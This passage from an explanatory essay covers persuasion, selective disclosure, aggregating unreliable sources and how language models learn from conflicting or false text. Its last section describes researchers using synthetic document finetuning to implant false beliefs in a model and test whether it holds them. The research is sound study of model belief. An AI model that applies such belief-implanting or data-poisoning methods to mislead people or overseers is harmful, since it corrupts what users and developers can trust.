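Since $d$ must be positive, the representative can convey $k$ ranges only if $b<1/(2k(k-1))$. For three ranges, the bias must be below 1/12, or about 0.083, so a bias of 0.1 allows only two. A bias of 0.05 allows three, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. Even a bias of 0.01, which most people would hardly notice, allows no more than seven.

On average, the speaker gains nothing from his bias. At a bias of 0.1, the doctor prescribes to 15% of patients three times in ten and to 65% seven times in ten. Her average is 50%, the same as if she always knew the truth. Both of them lose from the vagueness and would be better off if he could commit himself to honesty. Both still prefer two messages to none, and two messages reduce the doctor's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031.

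There is always another equilibrium in which the doctor ignores whatever the speaker says, so the speaker has no reason to say anything informative. Game theorists call this babbling. The model therefore shows how much information could get across but doesn't guarantee that any will.

The model also assumes that the doctor knows the representative's bias exactly, but someone who finds the representative's words quoted on a website probably won't. It further assumes that speakers lose nothing by lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* cites evidence that people are averse to lying, so real speakers may reveal more than the model predicts.

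### The prosecutor who never lies

A speaker can also influence an audience by choosing what to find out, without lying, exaggerating or hiding anything. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who must report the full result of his investigation to a judge, but who decides which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the experts.

The prosecutor wants convictions, whether or not the defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, so she would acquit everyone if there were no investigation and convict 30% if the investigation were perfect.

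The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the investigation points to all of them and to 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of these 60 defendants are guilty, so the judge puts the probability of guilt at exactly 0.5 in each case and convicts all 60.

The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as he could, and she makes no mistake in her reasoning. She puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at zero in the other 40%, which averages to the correct figure of 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the need to average out correctly is the only constraint on how a speaker can shape a rational audience's beliefs.

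The strategy depends on the judge having only two options. She was going to acquit anyway, so the prosecutor loses nothing by convincing her that 40 of the defendants are certainly innocent. She convicts when the probability of guilt reaches 0.5, so he gains nothing by making her more certain than that about the others. He therefore groups the guilty with as many innocent people as he can without the probability falling below 0.5.

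The prosecutor's investigation doesn't make the judge's verdicts more accurate overall. If she acquitted everyone without it, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants and wrong about the 30 guilty ones. With the investigation, she convicts all 30 guilty defendants but also 30 innocent ones, so she is still right about 70.

The example is slightly fragile because at exactly 0.5 the judge is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor wants. But he could give her a definite reason to convict by clearing one more innocent person, and would still get 59 convictions. A stricter standard of proof would reduce his convictions much more. If the judge required a probability of 0.9, he could win at most 0.3/0.9 of the cases, about 33%, which is barely more than the 30% he would win if she knew who was guilty.

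"The investigation pointed to guilt" would be conclusive if the investigation were perfect, but here it has a likelihood ratio of 7/3. Someone who reads only that sentence in a newspaper and assumes the investigation was neutral will be much too confident that the defendant is guilty, even though nobody lied. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply the same analysis to lobby groups that pay for studies and companies that offer free trials.

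### When silence gives the seller away

Unlike the prosecutor, sellers usually don't have to report everything they find. A law against false advertising may stop a company from making untrue claims, but the company can often leave out whatever it likes. This seems like a great advantage for anyone with a bad product.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) showed that under certain conditions a salesman gains nothing from being able to conceal facts about his product. In the model he can't misreport those facts, only withhold them, and the buyer knows this. In equilibrium he reveals everything that matters to her decision. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument a year earlier.

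Suppose there are ten drugs whose quality runs from 1 to 10, each made by a company that can prove its score. If every company kept quiet, buyers would assume each drug was average, 5.5. The makers of drugs 6 to 10 don't want to be taken for average, so they publish their scores. Buyers now know that a company that says nothing has a drug between 1 and 5, and assume 3, so the makers of drugs 4 and 5 publish too. The average of those left is 2, so the maker of drug 3 publishes, and then so does the maker of drug 2. The maker of drug 1 can stay silent, but buyers will then know that its drug scores 1. Economists call this unravelling.

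Milgrom's own proof is shorter. The salesman will never send a report that makes the buyer think worse of his product than the plain facts would, because he could always give her the facts. So her beliefs are always at least as favourable as the truth. But a rational buyer's beliefs must match the truth on average, so if they are never too low, they can never be too high either, and must be right every time.

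The buyer works out the truth by assuming the worst about anything she has not been told, which Milgrom calls extreme scepticism. She treats true but vague statements the same way. If a company says its drug scores "at least 5", she takes the score to be 5, because a company with a 6 would have said "at least 6".

Real sellers manage to hide so much because buyers don't always know that there is something to disclose, as the argument requires. Milgrom notes that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Suppose instead that a company has a reliable test result for its drug 70% of the time and no result otherwise, and that buyers can't tell which. It publishes good results and keeps quiet about bad ones. If half of all drugs work, 65% of companies will be silent: 15% have a working drug and no result, 15% have a useless drug and no result, and 35% have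 a bad result to hide. Silence therefore lowers the probability that the drug works from 0.5 to 0.15/0.65, or 0.23. Publishing a bad result would lower it to zero, so a company with a bad result stays quiet.

The seller must also want the buyer to know the truth when the truth is good. This isn't always so in a negotiation. A customer who proves to a monopolist how much she would pay for something can expect to pay exactly that much, so she may prefer to keep it to herself.

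The audience also has to be sceptical. Someone who infers nothing from silence will go on thinking that drug 1 is about average. A reader may also have time for only a few facts. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only $k$ of the available facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the $k$ most favourable. The buyer allows for this by assuming that the rest are no better than the worst one he reported. The example in *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) is a furnace salesman with a chart that makes one model look cheaper over its lifetime. A customer who knows this argument will wonder which other charts he could have brought.

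How strongly a favourable fact supports a claim depends on how many facts the speaker had to choose from. Suppose that a trial succeeds half the time if the drug works and 5% of the time, by luck, if it is useless. If a company runs one trial and it succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 10, meaning that the result is ten times as likely if the drug works. If the company runs ten trials and publishes one success, the ratio is only about 2.5, because a useless drug has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten trials. With 50 trials, the ratio is 1.08. The company publishes the same true sentence in every case, "A controlled trial found that the drug works." That sentence is as good evidence as the tester's report if the company ran one trial, but hardly better than the advertiser's claim if it ran 50.

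### The trials that nobody published

Companies have done this with real drugs. It is normally hard to show, because researchers have to find unpublished trials before they can count them. In the United States, though, drug companies must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use in an application for approval. They must say in advance how they will measure success, and hand over the raw data afterwards. The FDA's files therefore include the failed trials as well as the successful ones.

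Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared these files with the medical journals for 12 antidepressants. The FDA had records of 74 trials with 12,564 patients. It had judged 38 positive, and journals published 37 of those. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and only three were published as negative or questionable.

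Of the 51 published articles, 48 (94%) were favourable, but according to the FDA, 51% of the trials were favourable. A language model trained on the journals alone would learn from the same 51 articles that a doctor could read.

The 11 misleading articles show how people can do this without inventing any data. In each trial, the drug had failed to beat a placebo by a statistically significant margin on the measure that the company had named in advance. Each article emphasized another result that had come out better. Two mentioned the original measure less prominently, and nine left it out.

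Of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive, 37 (97%) produced a favourable article, as did 11 of the 36 (31%) that it did not consider positive. This gives a favourable article a likelihood ratio of about 3.2, which makes it much stronger evidence than an advertisement but much weaker than most doctors would expect from a medical journal.

Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes, which here measure how much more patients improved on the drug than on a placebo, in standard deviations. The effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's complete data, so publication had inflated the apparent benefit by 32%. For single drugs the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. But 0.31 is still clearly above zero, so a reader who concluded from the journals that antidepressants beat placebos in these trials was right, though she would have overestimated the benefit.

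Turner and colleagues say they can't tell whether companies didn't submit the disappointing trials or journals rejected them. Either way, a published article can mislead a reader about a drug even if the researchers who wrote it were scrupulous, because someone else selected it for publication.

Of the 23 trials that were never published, 22 were not positive, so a doctor who, like Milgrom's sceptical buyer, assumed the worst about every missing trial would have been wrong only once. But she would have had to know that the trials existed, and she could not have learned that from the journals.

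Since then it has become easier to find out which trials were run and what they found. In 2004 a group of leading medical editors announced that they would publish only trials registered publicly at the start, and a 2007 US law required registration for many trials and made companies report basic results. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones. By the paper's count, the share of negative trials reported accurately rose from 11% in the older trials to 47%.

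The gap in effect size also shrank, from 0.10 to 0.05, and it vanished when Turner and colleagues looked only at doses the FDA had clearly approved. The sample is small, and five of the six unpublished trials tested one drug, vilazodone. Still, the improvement was in the negative trials, the ones there was most reason to hide. They think the new rules probably played a major part, although lawsuits and bad publicity might have had much the same effect without them.

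A register only helps if companies use it and readers look at it. Turner and colleagues report that US authorities had left uncollected more than $5 billion in fines for late or missing results, and that many journals still published trials registered late or not at all. They favour a stronger remedy, Registered Reports, in which a journal decides, before researchers carry out a study, whether to publish it. More than 300 journals had adopted this by late 2021, but the major medical journals were slow to do so.

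## Can truth be recovered by comparing many speakers?

Someone who doesn't trust an estate agent about the well can ask the neighbours. A language model learns from millions of writers, and sometimes their mistakes and lies cancel out and leave the truth. This works best when people go wrong for different reasons and fails badly when they share the same one.

### Counting votes

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument for trusting a crowd in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, his theorem is about a group that chooses between two answers, such as guilty or innocent, by majority vote. It assumes that the voters are competent, meaning that each is right with the same probability $p$, which is above one half. It also assumes that they are independent, so that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. For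 an odd number $n$ of voters, the probability that the majority is right is

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

which gets closer and closer to 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, three voters are right 65% of the time, 11 are right 75% of the time and 101 are right 98% of the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, 101 of them are right just 2% of the time.

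A body of text can easily fail the competence assumption. With four advertisers to every tester, as in the earlier example, even a useless drug gets praise in 81% of passages, so a majority vote approves every drug. A drug that works gets praise in 97%, so a reader who knows the mix of writers can treat 96% as evidence that a drug works and 83% as evidence that it doesn't. Without knowing the proportion of advertisers, she couldn't tell whether 83% was high or low.

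Independence is harder to get. Suppose all voters see the same evidence. On four questions in five it points to the right answer, and each voter is right 70% of the time. On the fifth it is misleading, and each voter is right only 30% of the time. Across all the questions, the average voter is right 62% of the time. A majority vote of 101 people is right about 80% of the time, and so is a majority vote of a million, because adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the misleading questions.

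Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the two assumptions are in fundamental tension. The example shows one way this can arise. Because the voters share evidence, they are competent but not independent across all questions. On any one question they are independent, but they are not competent if the evidence misleads them. In an earlier paper (2012), they proved a more modest theorem from assumptions they consider defensible, in which large crowds can be wrong but still do better than small groups.

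### Learning whom to trust

A reader could also give more weight to reliable writers, but to measure their reliability she would need to know which of their claims are true, which is what she is trying to find out. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating the right answers and each observer's error rate together, when neither is known. Dawid and Skene were interested in errors in patients' records.

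The method starts from a rough guess and then repeats two steps, described in Toloka's documentation for its software version, *DawidSkene*. The first uses the current error rates to calculate the probability of each possible answer. The second uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates.

Suppose that three travellers, Ada, Ben and Cal, have each reported whether the same 100 wells are clean. Ada is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cal 60%, but the reader doesn't know this. To keep the sums short, assume that half the wells are clean and that each traveller is as accurate about clean wells as about foul ones. If they make their mistakes independently, the reports will look like this on average:

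| Who disagrees with the other two | Number of wells | Chance that the dissenter is right, first round | The same chance at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 44 | – | – |
| Ada | 12 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Ben | 14 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Cal | 30 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The reader starts by assuming that the majority is always right. Ada is in the majority at 88 wells, Ben at 86 and Cal at 70, so the reader first estimates their accuracy at 88%, 86% and 70%.

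The reader then goes back to the wells. Where Ada says "clean" and the other two say "foul", Ada's report multiplies the odds that the well is clean by 0.88/0.12, or 7.3. Ben's report divides them by 6.1 and Cal's divides them by 2.3. The odds come to about 0.51, which is a probability of 0.34. The reader now gives Ada about a one-third chance of being right about each of these 12 wells, instead of treating her as wrong about all of them.

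Counting the wells again with these fractions gives accuracies of about 86%, 84% and 63%. Cal's accuracy has dropped the most, so his vote against Ada now counts for less, and in the second round the chance that she is right when the other two disagree with her rises to 0.42. The estimates take dozens more rounds to settle at 90%, 80% and 60%, and Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure".

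By the end, the reader has learned, without looking into any well, to side with Ada even when both the others disagree with her. The reader gets 90 wells right on average, compared with about 88 for a majority vote.

The full method also handles questions with more than two answers, and it gives each source a separate error rate for each possible true answer. Separate rates matter for a source like the advertiser, who is nearly always right about drugs that work but rarely right about those that don't.

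### The same reports with true and false swapped

The accuracies in this example can also be worked out directly. Let $s=2a-1$, where $a$ is a traveller's accuracy, so that $s$ is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. For two independent travellers, the share of wells they agree about minus the share they disagree about equals the product of their values of $s$. Ada and Ben agree about 74 wells and disagree about 26, which gives 0.48. The figure is 0.16 for Ada and Cal and 0.12 for Ben and Cal. Then

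$$s_{\text{Ada}}^2=\frac{0.48\times0.16}{0.12}=0.64\qquad\text{so}\qquad s_{\text{Ada}}=\pm0.8$$

Ada is 90% accurate if we take the positive root and 10% accurate if we take the negative root, which also makes Ben 20% accurate and Cal 40%. With the negative root, every well that would be judged clean using the positive root is probably foul.

More reports cannot settle which reading is right. A traveller's report has probability $a$ if it matches the truth and $1-a$ if it doesn't. Swapping true and false at every well turns each match into a mismatch, so if we also replace every $a$ by $1-a$, the reports are exactly as probable as before. Dawid and Skene's full method has the same symmetry, as long as the error rates and the overall share of clean wells are swapped too.

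The reader reached the first reading because she started by trusting the majority. If she had started by assuming that the minority was always right, the same two steps would have led her to the opposite reading. She therefore relied on Condorcet's assumption that most sources do better than chance. That assumption is quite safe for claims about wells, since people who drink from them soon find out if a claim is wrong, but it is less safe for a medical myth that most people repeat.

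The alternative is an anchor, a fact that someone has established without relying on anyone's word, such as a measurement, a checked proof or the output of a program. Suppose the reader tests a well that all three travellers called clean, and it is clean. The first reading gave this a probability of 0.982 and the second gave it 0.018, so the result favours the first by 54 to 1. Testing a well where Ada disagreed with the other two would tell the reader much less. The two readings give her a 0.6 and a 0.4 chance of being right there, so the result could favour one of them by only 3 to 2.

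### Two drugs and one trial

An anchor can also help with a claim that nobody has tested. Suppose a source is equally likely to be a tester, who is right about 90% of drugs, or an advertiser, who praises 99% of drugs whether or not they work. The source praises two drugs, A and B, each of which had a 50% chance of working, independently of the other.

Without knowing which drugs work, a reader expects a tester to praise half of them, so a tester praises both A and B with probability 0.25. An advertiser does so with probability 0.98. The probability that the source is a tester therefore drops from 0.5 to

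$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.9801}\approx0.20$$

If the source is a tester, B works with probability 0.9, and if it is an advertiser, the probability stays at 0.5. The overall probability that B works is 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0.5, or about 0.58.

A trial then shows that A doesn't work. The trial did not test B, but the source praised A, which a tester probably would not have done. The probability that the source is a tester therefore falls to 0.05, and the probability that B works falls to 0.52. The table compares this with other things the reader might have learned about the source. The source praises B in every row.

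| What the reader knows about drug A | Probability that the source is a tester | Probability that B works |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| The source praised A | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| The source praised A, and a trial shows that A works | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| The source praised A, and a trial shows that A fails | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| The source criticised A | 0.96 | 0.88 |

Praise for A makes B only slightly less likely to work, because an advertiser would also praise A. Criticism of A is strong evidence that B works. The reader can use this evidence without running a trial, but only because she already knows how testers and advertisers behave, and somebody must have learned that by checking whether some drugs worked.

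A system that learned from text in this way would have to keep track of who wrote what, or at least which passages probably came from the same kind of writer. It could then use a few thousand checked facts to judge many more unchecked claims.

### Copies

So far the sources have made their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that two websites reprint the reports of Cal, the least accurate of the three travellers, word for word, and the reader takes them for two more travellers. Cal and his copies now have three of the five votes at every well, so the reader first estimates their accuracy at 100%. Ada gets 58%, the share of wells where she agrees with Cal. Further rounds change nothing, because Cal is never wrong according to these estimates.

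Much text repeats other text. Hundreds of newspapers may print one agency's story, and students copy from an encyclopedia entry that was taken from a newspaper. Counting these copies as independent sources is a mistake, but they don't always look alike because people paraphrase.

Scholars who edit ancient texts detect copying by looking for shared mistakes. Two scribes who left out the same line probably worked from the same manuscript, whereas they could both have written the right word while working from different ones. This method too needs some knowledge that doesn't come from counting manuscripts, because the editor has to be able to recognise a mistake.

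Even people who check for themselves can make the same mistake. In 1923 the zoologist Theophilus Painter reported that human cells have 48 chromosomes. Other biologists checked under their own microscopes and also found 48, and textbooks gave that number until 1956, when Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan showed that it was 46. The cells were hard to prepare, and the biologists knew what number to expect. In a library from 1950, almost every text that gave a number would have said 48, and the Dawid–Skene method would have rated anyone who disagreed as less reliable.

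### Models that have read only old books

Researchers have begun to train language models on old texts, which lets them see what a model learns about a false belief when no writer in its training text knew it was false. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They warn that the model reflects the culture and values of those texts, so it can offend users.

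Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture, but on text from the web. With the same amount of computing, talkie did about as well as its twin on core language understanding and numeracy, but worse on tests of knowledge. About half of the gap disappeared when they left out questions that would have made no sense in 1930. They suspect that badly scanned pages and a different mix of subjects account for much of the rest.

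Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested where the knowledge of models trained on historical text stops. Their model, TypewriterLM, was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They gave it and several similar models short descriptions of historical events and measured the loss, which was higher for events after each model's cutoff date. For Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on modern text, the loss stayed roughly flat. They also asked the models to explain and date events. The conversational version of talkie could do this for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and practically none after it.

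TypewriterLM had, however, learned about a few later events, including the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to library volumes with misleading dates. A catalogue may list a journal under the year it first appeared, so the filter had let in issues published decades later. The earlier books contained no hint of these events, so the model could not have inferred them by comparing those books.

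An outdated theory is a harder case than a future event, because the evidence against it may already be in print. A very capable reader in 1930 might have noticed that some published observation didn't fit the textbooks. That would mean giving one measurement more weight than a hundred opinions, which is different from counting votes. Levine and colleagues want to use models like talkie to study this, for instance by testing whether they can come up with inventions made after their cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter. Their models are still far from this. Given examples of Python code to learn from, they could write some correct programs, but only single lines or small changes to the examples.

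Old text isn't a fair sample of old opinion either. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's library. Most people in 1913 never wrote a book, so a view held by most of the authors in that library could easily have been a minority view among the public. Luo and colleagues say only that the model reflects "one possible 1913 worldview". Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, report a colleague's argument that these models also depend on which documents survived, which were digitised and which languages dominate. They are still optimistic about the models, and built a family of them called Ranke-4B, which they say reproduces the beliefs and uncertainties of its period more reliably than a modern model told to play a part. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, had people talk to talkie, but they caution that such conversations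 don't establish what the population of the time believed.

### Which sentences agree?

Comparing speakers requires knowing when they agree. Ada, Ben and Cal answered yes or no, but writers use sentences, and the wording alone doesn't show that "The well is clean" conflicts with "Two children fell ill after drinking there." It is controversial whether a system that has only seen text could learn to recognize such conflicts.

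Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate, and training text contains only the language.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story about two people stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages along an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks what she can make from some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, and Bender and Koller argue that it can't help.

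One reply is that speakers' intentions affect which sentences they put together, so text contains traces of those intentions. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) formalized this idea in a proof about entailment in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat", but not the other way round.

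Their simplest case is a speaker who picks sentences at random from all those she believes. Let $w$ be a complete set of beliefs, $p(w)$ the probability that a writer holds it, and $n(w)$ the number of sentences that are true according to it. The probability that a text starts with sentence $x$ followed by sentence $y$, and the probability that it starts with $x$ twice, are

$$p(xy)=\sum_{w:\;x,\,y\text{ true}}\frac{p(w)}{n(w)^2}\qquad\qquad p(xx)=\sum_{w:\;x\text{ true}}\frac{p(w)}{n(w)^2}$$

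The first sum leaves out any set of beliefs on which $x$ is true and $y$ is false. If there are no such sets, the sums are equal and $x$ entails $y$. Otherwise the first sum is smaller, because the proof assumes that every possible set of beliefs has some chance of being held by a writer. So anyone who knew the exact probabilities of texts could tell which sentences entail which, without knowing anything about the things the sentences describe.

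Nobody talks like this, so Merrill and colleagues went on to speakers who follow a version of Grice's maxims, trying to tell the listener as much as possible in as few words as possible. After "I have two cats", such a speaker has almost no reason to add "I have a cat". It would be as pointless as saying "I have a cat" twice. For these speakers, $x$ entails $y$ when

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{end})}=\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{end})}$$

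where "end" means that the speaker stops there. They later published a correction, because a sentence that nearly contradicts the one before it can pass the same test.

The proof applies to an ideal model that has the probabilities exactly right. Merrill and colleagues calculate that estimating them by counting sentences in real text would require about $10^{10}$ sentences to test sentences of four words, which is roughly what GPT-3 was trained on. Testing sentences of ten words would require $10^{17}$. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but training does little to make its estimate of $p(yy)$ accurate, because people hardly ever say the same thing twice in a row. In an artificial language with seven sentences and three possible worlds, simple models trained on up to ten million texts did separate entailments from other sentence pairs better than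 chance.

The result weakens the claim that text can teach a system nothing about meaning, but it doesn't fully answer Bender and Koller. They asked how sentences relate to speakers' intentions and to the world, while entailment relates sentences to one another. The result helps even less with finding out what is true. Merrill and colleagues note that their speakers only need to say what they believe, which may be false. From a library full of confident errors, a system could still learn that "Humans have exactly 48 chromosomes" entails "Humans have more than 40", but not how many chromosomes humans actually have.

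Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then tried the test on language models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using several collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled as entailments or not. The models' probabilities distinguished the two groups well above chance, and models that predicted text better usually did better at this too. But the theory predicts that an entailed sentence will be an unusually improbable continuation, and on the general collections it was an unusually probable one. The original test worked better than the reversed one only in some special cases, such as sentences that differ in "and" and "or".

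The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than Grice's maxims would suggest. Merrill and colleagues searched six kinds of text for sentences that followed logically from the five before them. These made up between 0.24% of sentences in Wikipedia and 1.88% in a collection of news articles. A speaker who avoided redundancy would produce at most about one in 100,000. Some of these sentences repeated a point for emphasis. For example, a customer whose beer came with a lemon in it added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Others summed up an argument or a complaint.

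Merrill and colleagues first suggested that the reversal occurs because speakers repeat themselves in case the listener missed something, but it persisted when they corrected for this. They think a more promising explanation is that a good explanation makes its conclusion easier to take in, so people go on to state conclusions the listener could have drawn alone. They also acknowledge that the models may have estimated the probabilities badly.

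Whatever the cause, the probabilities contained information about entailment, but interpreting them with a plausible theory of how people talk gave reversed answers. Merrill and colleagues found this out because people had already labelled the pairs. They could not have detected the reversal from the text and the theory alone.

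## What do models take from conflicting or unreliable texts?

A careful reader of conflicting texts works out which sources tend to be right and gives their claims more weight. Researchers test how far language models do this by training them on texts with deliberate errors, or by showing them documents that contradict each other and asking questions.

### Half right, half wrong

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one in the same format. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one version of the text and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in another.

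The obvious test is whether a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than the wrong one, but a model can pass it without preferring the truth. Suppose that a problem has ten possible wrong answers, and the model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.05, so the correct answer wins every comparison. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that his program could have produced:

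$$\text{share}=\frac{c}{c+w_1+w_2+\dots+w_n}$$

Here $c$ is the probability the model gives to the correct solution, and $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the probabilities it gives to the $n$ possible wrong ones.

A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores exactly 0.500 on this measure, however many wrong answers there are.

With random errors, the share was 59.0% for a model with 86 million parameters, so training favoured the truth, but only modestly. In the simpler test, the correct solution won 87.4% of the comparisons, which made the preference look much stronger. Smaller models scored below 50%, partly because they spread probability over wrong answers that never appeared in the text. On a second set of problems, the largest model scored 59.4%, and a model with 12 million parameters already showed the preference.

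The preference disappeared when the false rule was consistent. The share was 43.5% to 48.8%, or 46.7% to 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model favoured it in 72% of comparisons. He also changed every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo" in Wikipedia paragraphs. Models trained on equal numbers of original and altered paragraphs showed no preference for the originals.

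One likely reason for the difference is that a model can work out a correct answer from the problem but has to memorise a random error. To test this, Krestnikov made the errors predictable. He added an amount to each correct product that depended on the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem. He trained larger models, with between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, on this text. Their share was about 43%, compared with about 55% when the errors were random. When he chose the errors by a rule too complicated for the models to learn, the share stayed above 50%.

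The wrong answers in the text had not necessarily become more probable than the correct ones. The models with 474 million parameters, for example, still gave the correct answer nearly twice the probability of the wrong answer that his rule would have produced. The share fell below half because they also gave some probability to other wrong answers. They may have been moving towards the false rule, or their probabilities may just have become more spread out across possible answers.

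The paper's title comes from an earlier explanation that training favours the truth because true answers are easier to compress. Krestnikov has withdrawn the evidence for this. One of the original experiments seemed to show that models reject complicated falsehoods, because the correct solution won 47% of comparisons against one false rule but 79% against a mixture of two. The share was actually 48% in both cases. Krestnikov also can't explain an exception to the main result, in which the correct solution did beat a false rule, winning 55.6% of comparisons when the rule altered only the first multiplication in each solution.

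These are small models trained on narrow text, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. Still, as Condorcet's theorem would suggest, the models favor the truth when the errors in their training text are scattered, but not when the errors are shared.

### A tag that proved reliable

Nothing in Krestnikov's solutions showed who had written them. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model learns more from a source that has been right before. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an openly available model, by training it further on a smaller collection of text.

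In the first stage, they gave famous people random aliases. The text contained definitions, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and separate questions and answers, such as "What did xyz do? Queen". Each definition began with one of two meaningless six-character tags. Definitions with one tag always matched the answers elsewhere in the text, while those with the other never did. For example, the text might identify abc as Socrates but also say that abc had lived in the UK.

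In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but left out the questions. When they then asked the questions, the model answered more of them correctly if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but clear over 20 repetitions, and nothing in the second stage had rewarded it. The model's loss was practically the same for both kinds of definition, so it predicted the unreliable ones just as well but used them less afterwards.

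Researchers only partly understand how this happens. Each training example pushes the model's weights in some direction. After the first stage, the push from a definition with the reliable tag was closer in direction to the push from questions about the same person, so learning the definition also helped with the questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't know what causes this alignment. They also couldn't explain why the model answered direct questions about an alias's name better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one.

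A learned preference for a source can also override better evidence. When the reliable tag was right about 95% of aliases in the first stage, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a definition fitted the answers it had been trained on. This effect disappeared when the tag was right only half the time.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, got a similar result with two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots, and the two sources disagreed about what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the text also included unsourced descriptions that matched those from one of the two sources. They then asked the model about the other 20.

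| How often the unsourced descriptions matched TechNews | How often the model gave TechNews's version for new chatbots |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

If one source is right 75% of the time and its only rival is right 25% of the time, always siding with the first gives the best chance of being right. The model nearly always did so. But this test only required it to recall a description. When the researchers tried to get it to behave like the chatbot that the better source had described, the early results were inconclusive.

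Both experiments used artificial text in which the sources' track records were easy to see. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that ordinary text could have a similar effect, because a Wikipedia article is more useful for predicting other texts than a post on 4chan, an anonymous forum. They did not test this on the kind of data developers use to train real models.

### Forty thousand false documents

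Researchers can also give a model a false belief on purpose. In synthetic document finetuning, one language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook chapters, academic papers and other documents that take a false claim for granted, and the researchers then train another model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues did this in *Believe It or Not* (2025) with Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model from Meta. For each of 24 false claims, they trained the model on 40,000 such documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

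They wanted to know whether the model had come to believe the claim or was just repeating it. Here, "believes" is shorthand for three things they could test.

1. **The model uses the claim in other tasks.** They trained one model on documents saying that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at the temperatures bakers use.
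2. **The model defends the claim.** They told it that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They also had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue against the claim over four rounds of conversation.
3. **The model represents the claim internally as it represents known facts.** For this they used truth probes, simple classifiers that try to separate true statements from false ones using the numbers inside a network.

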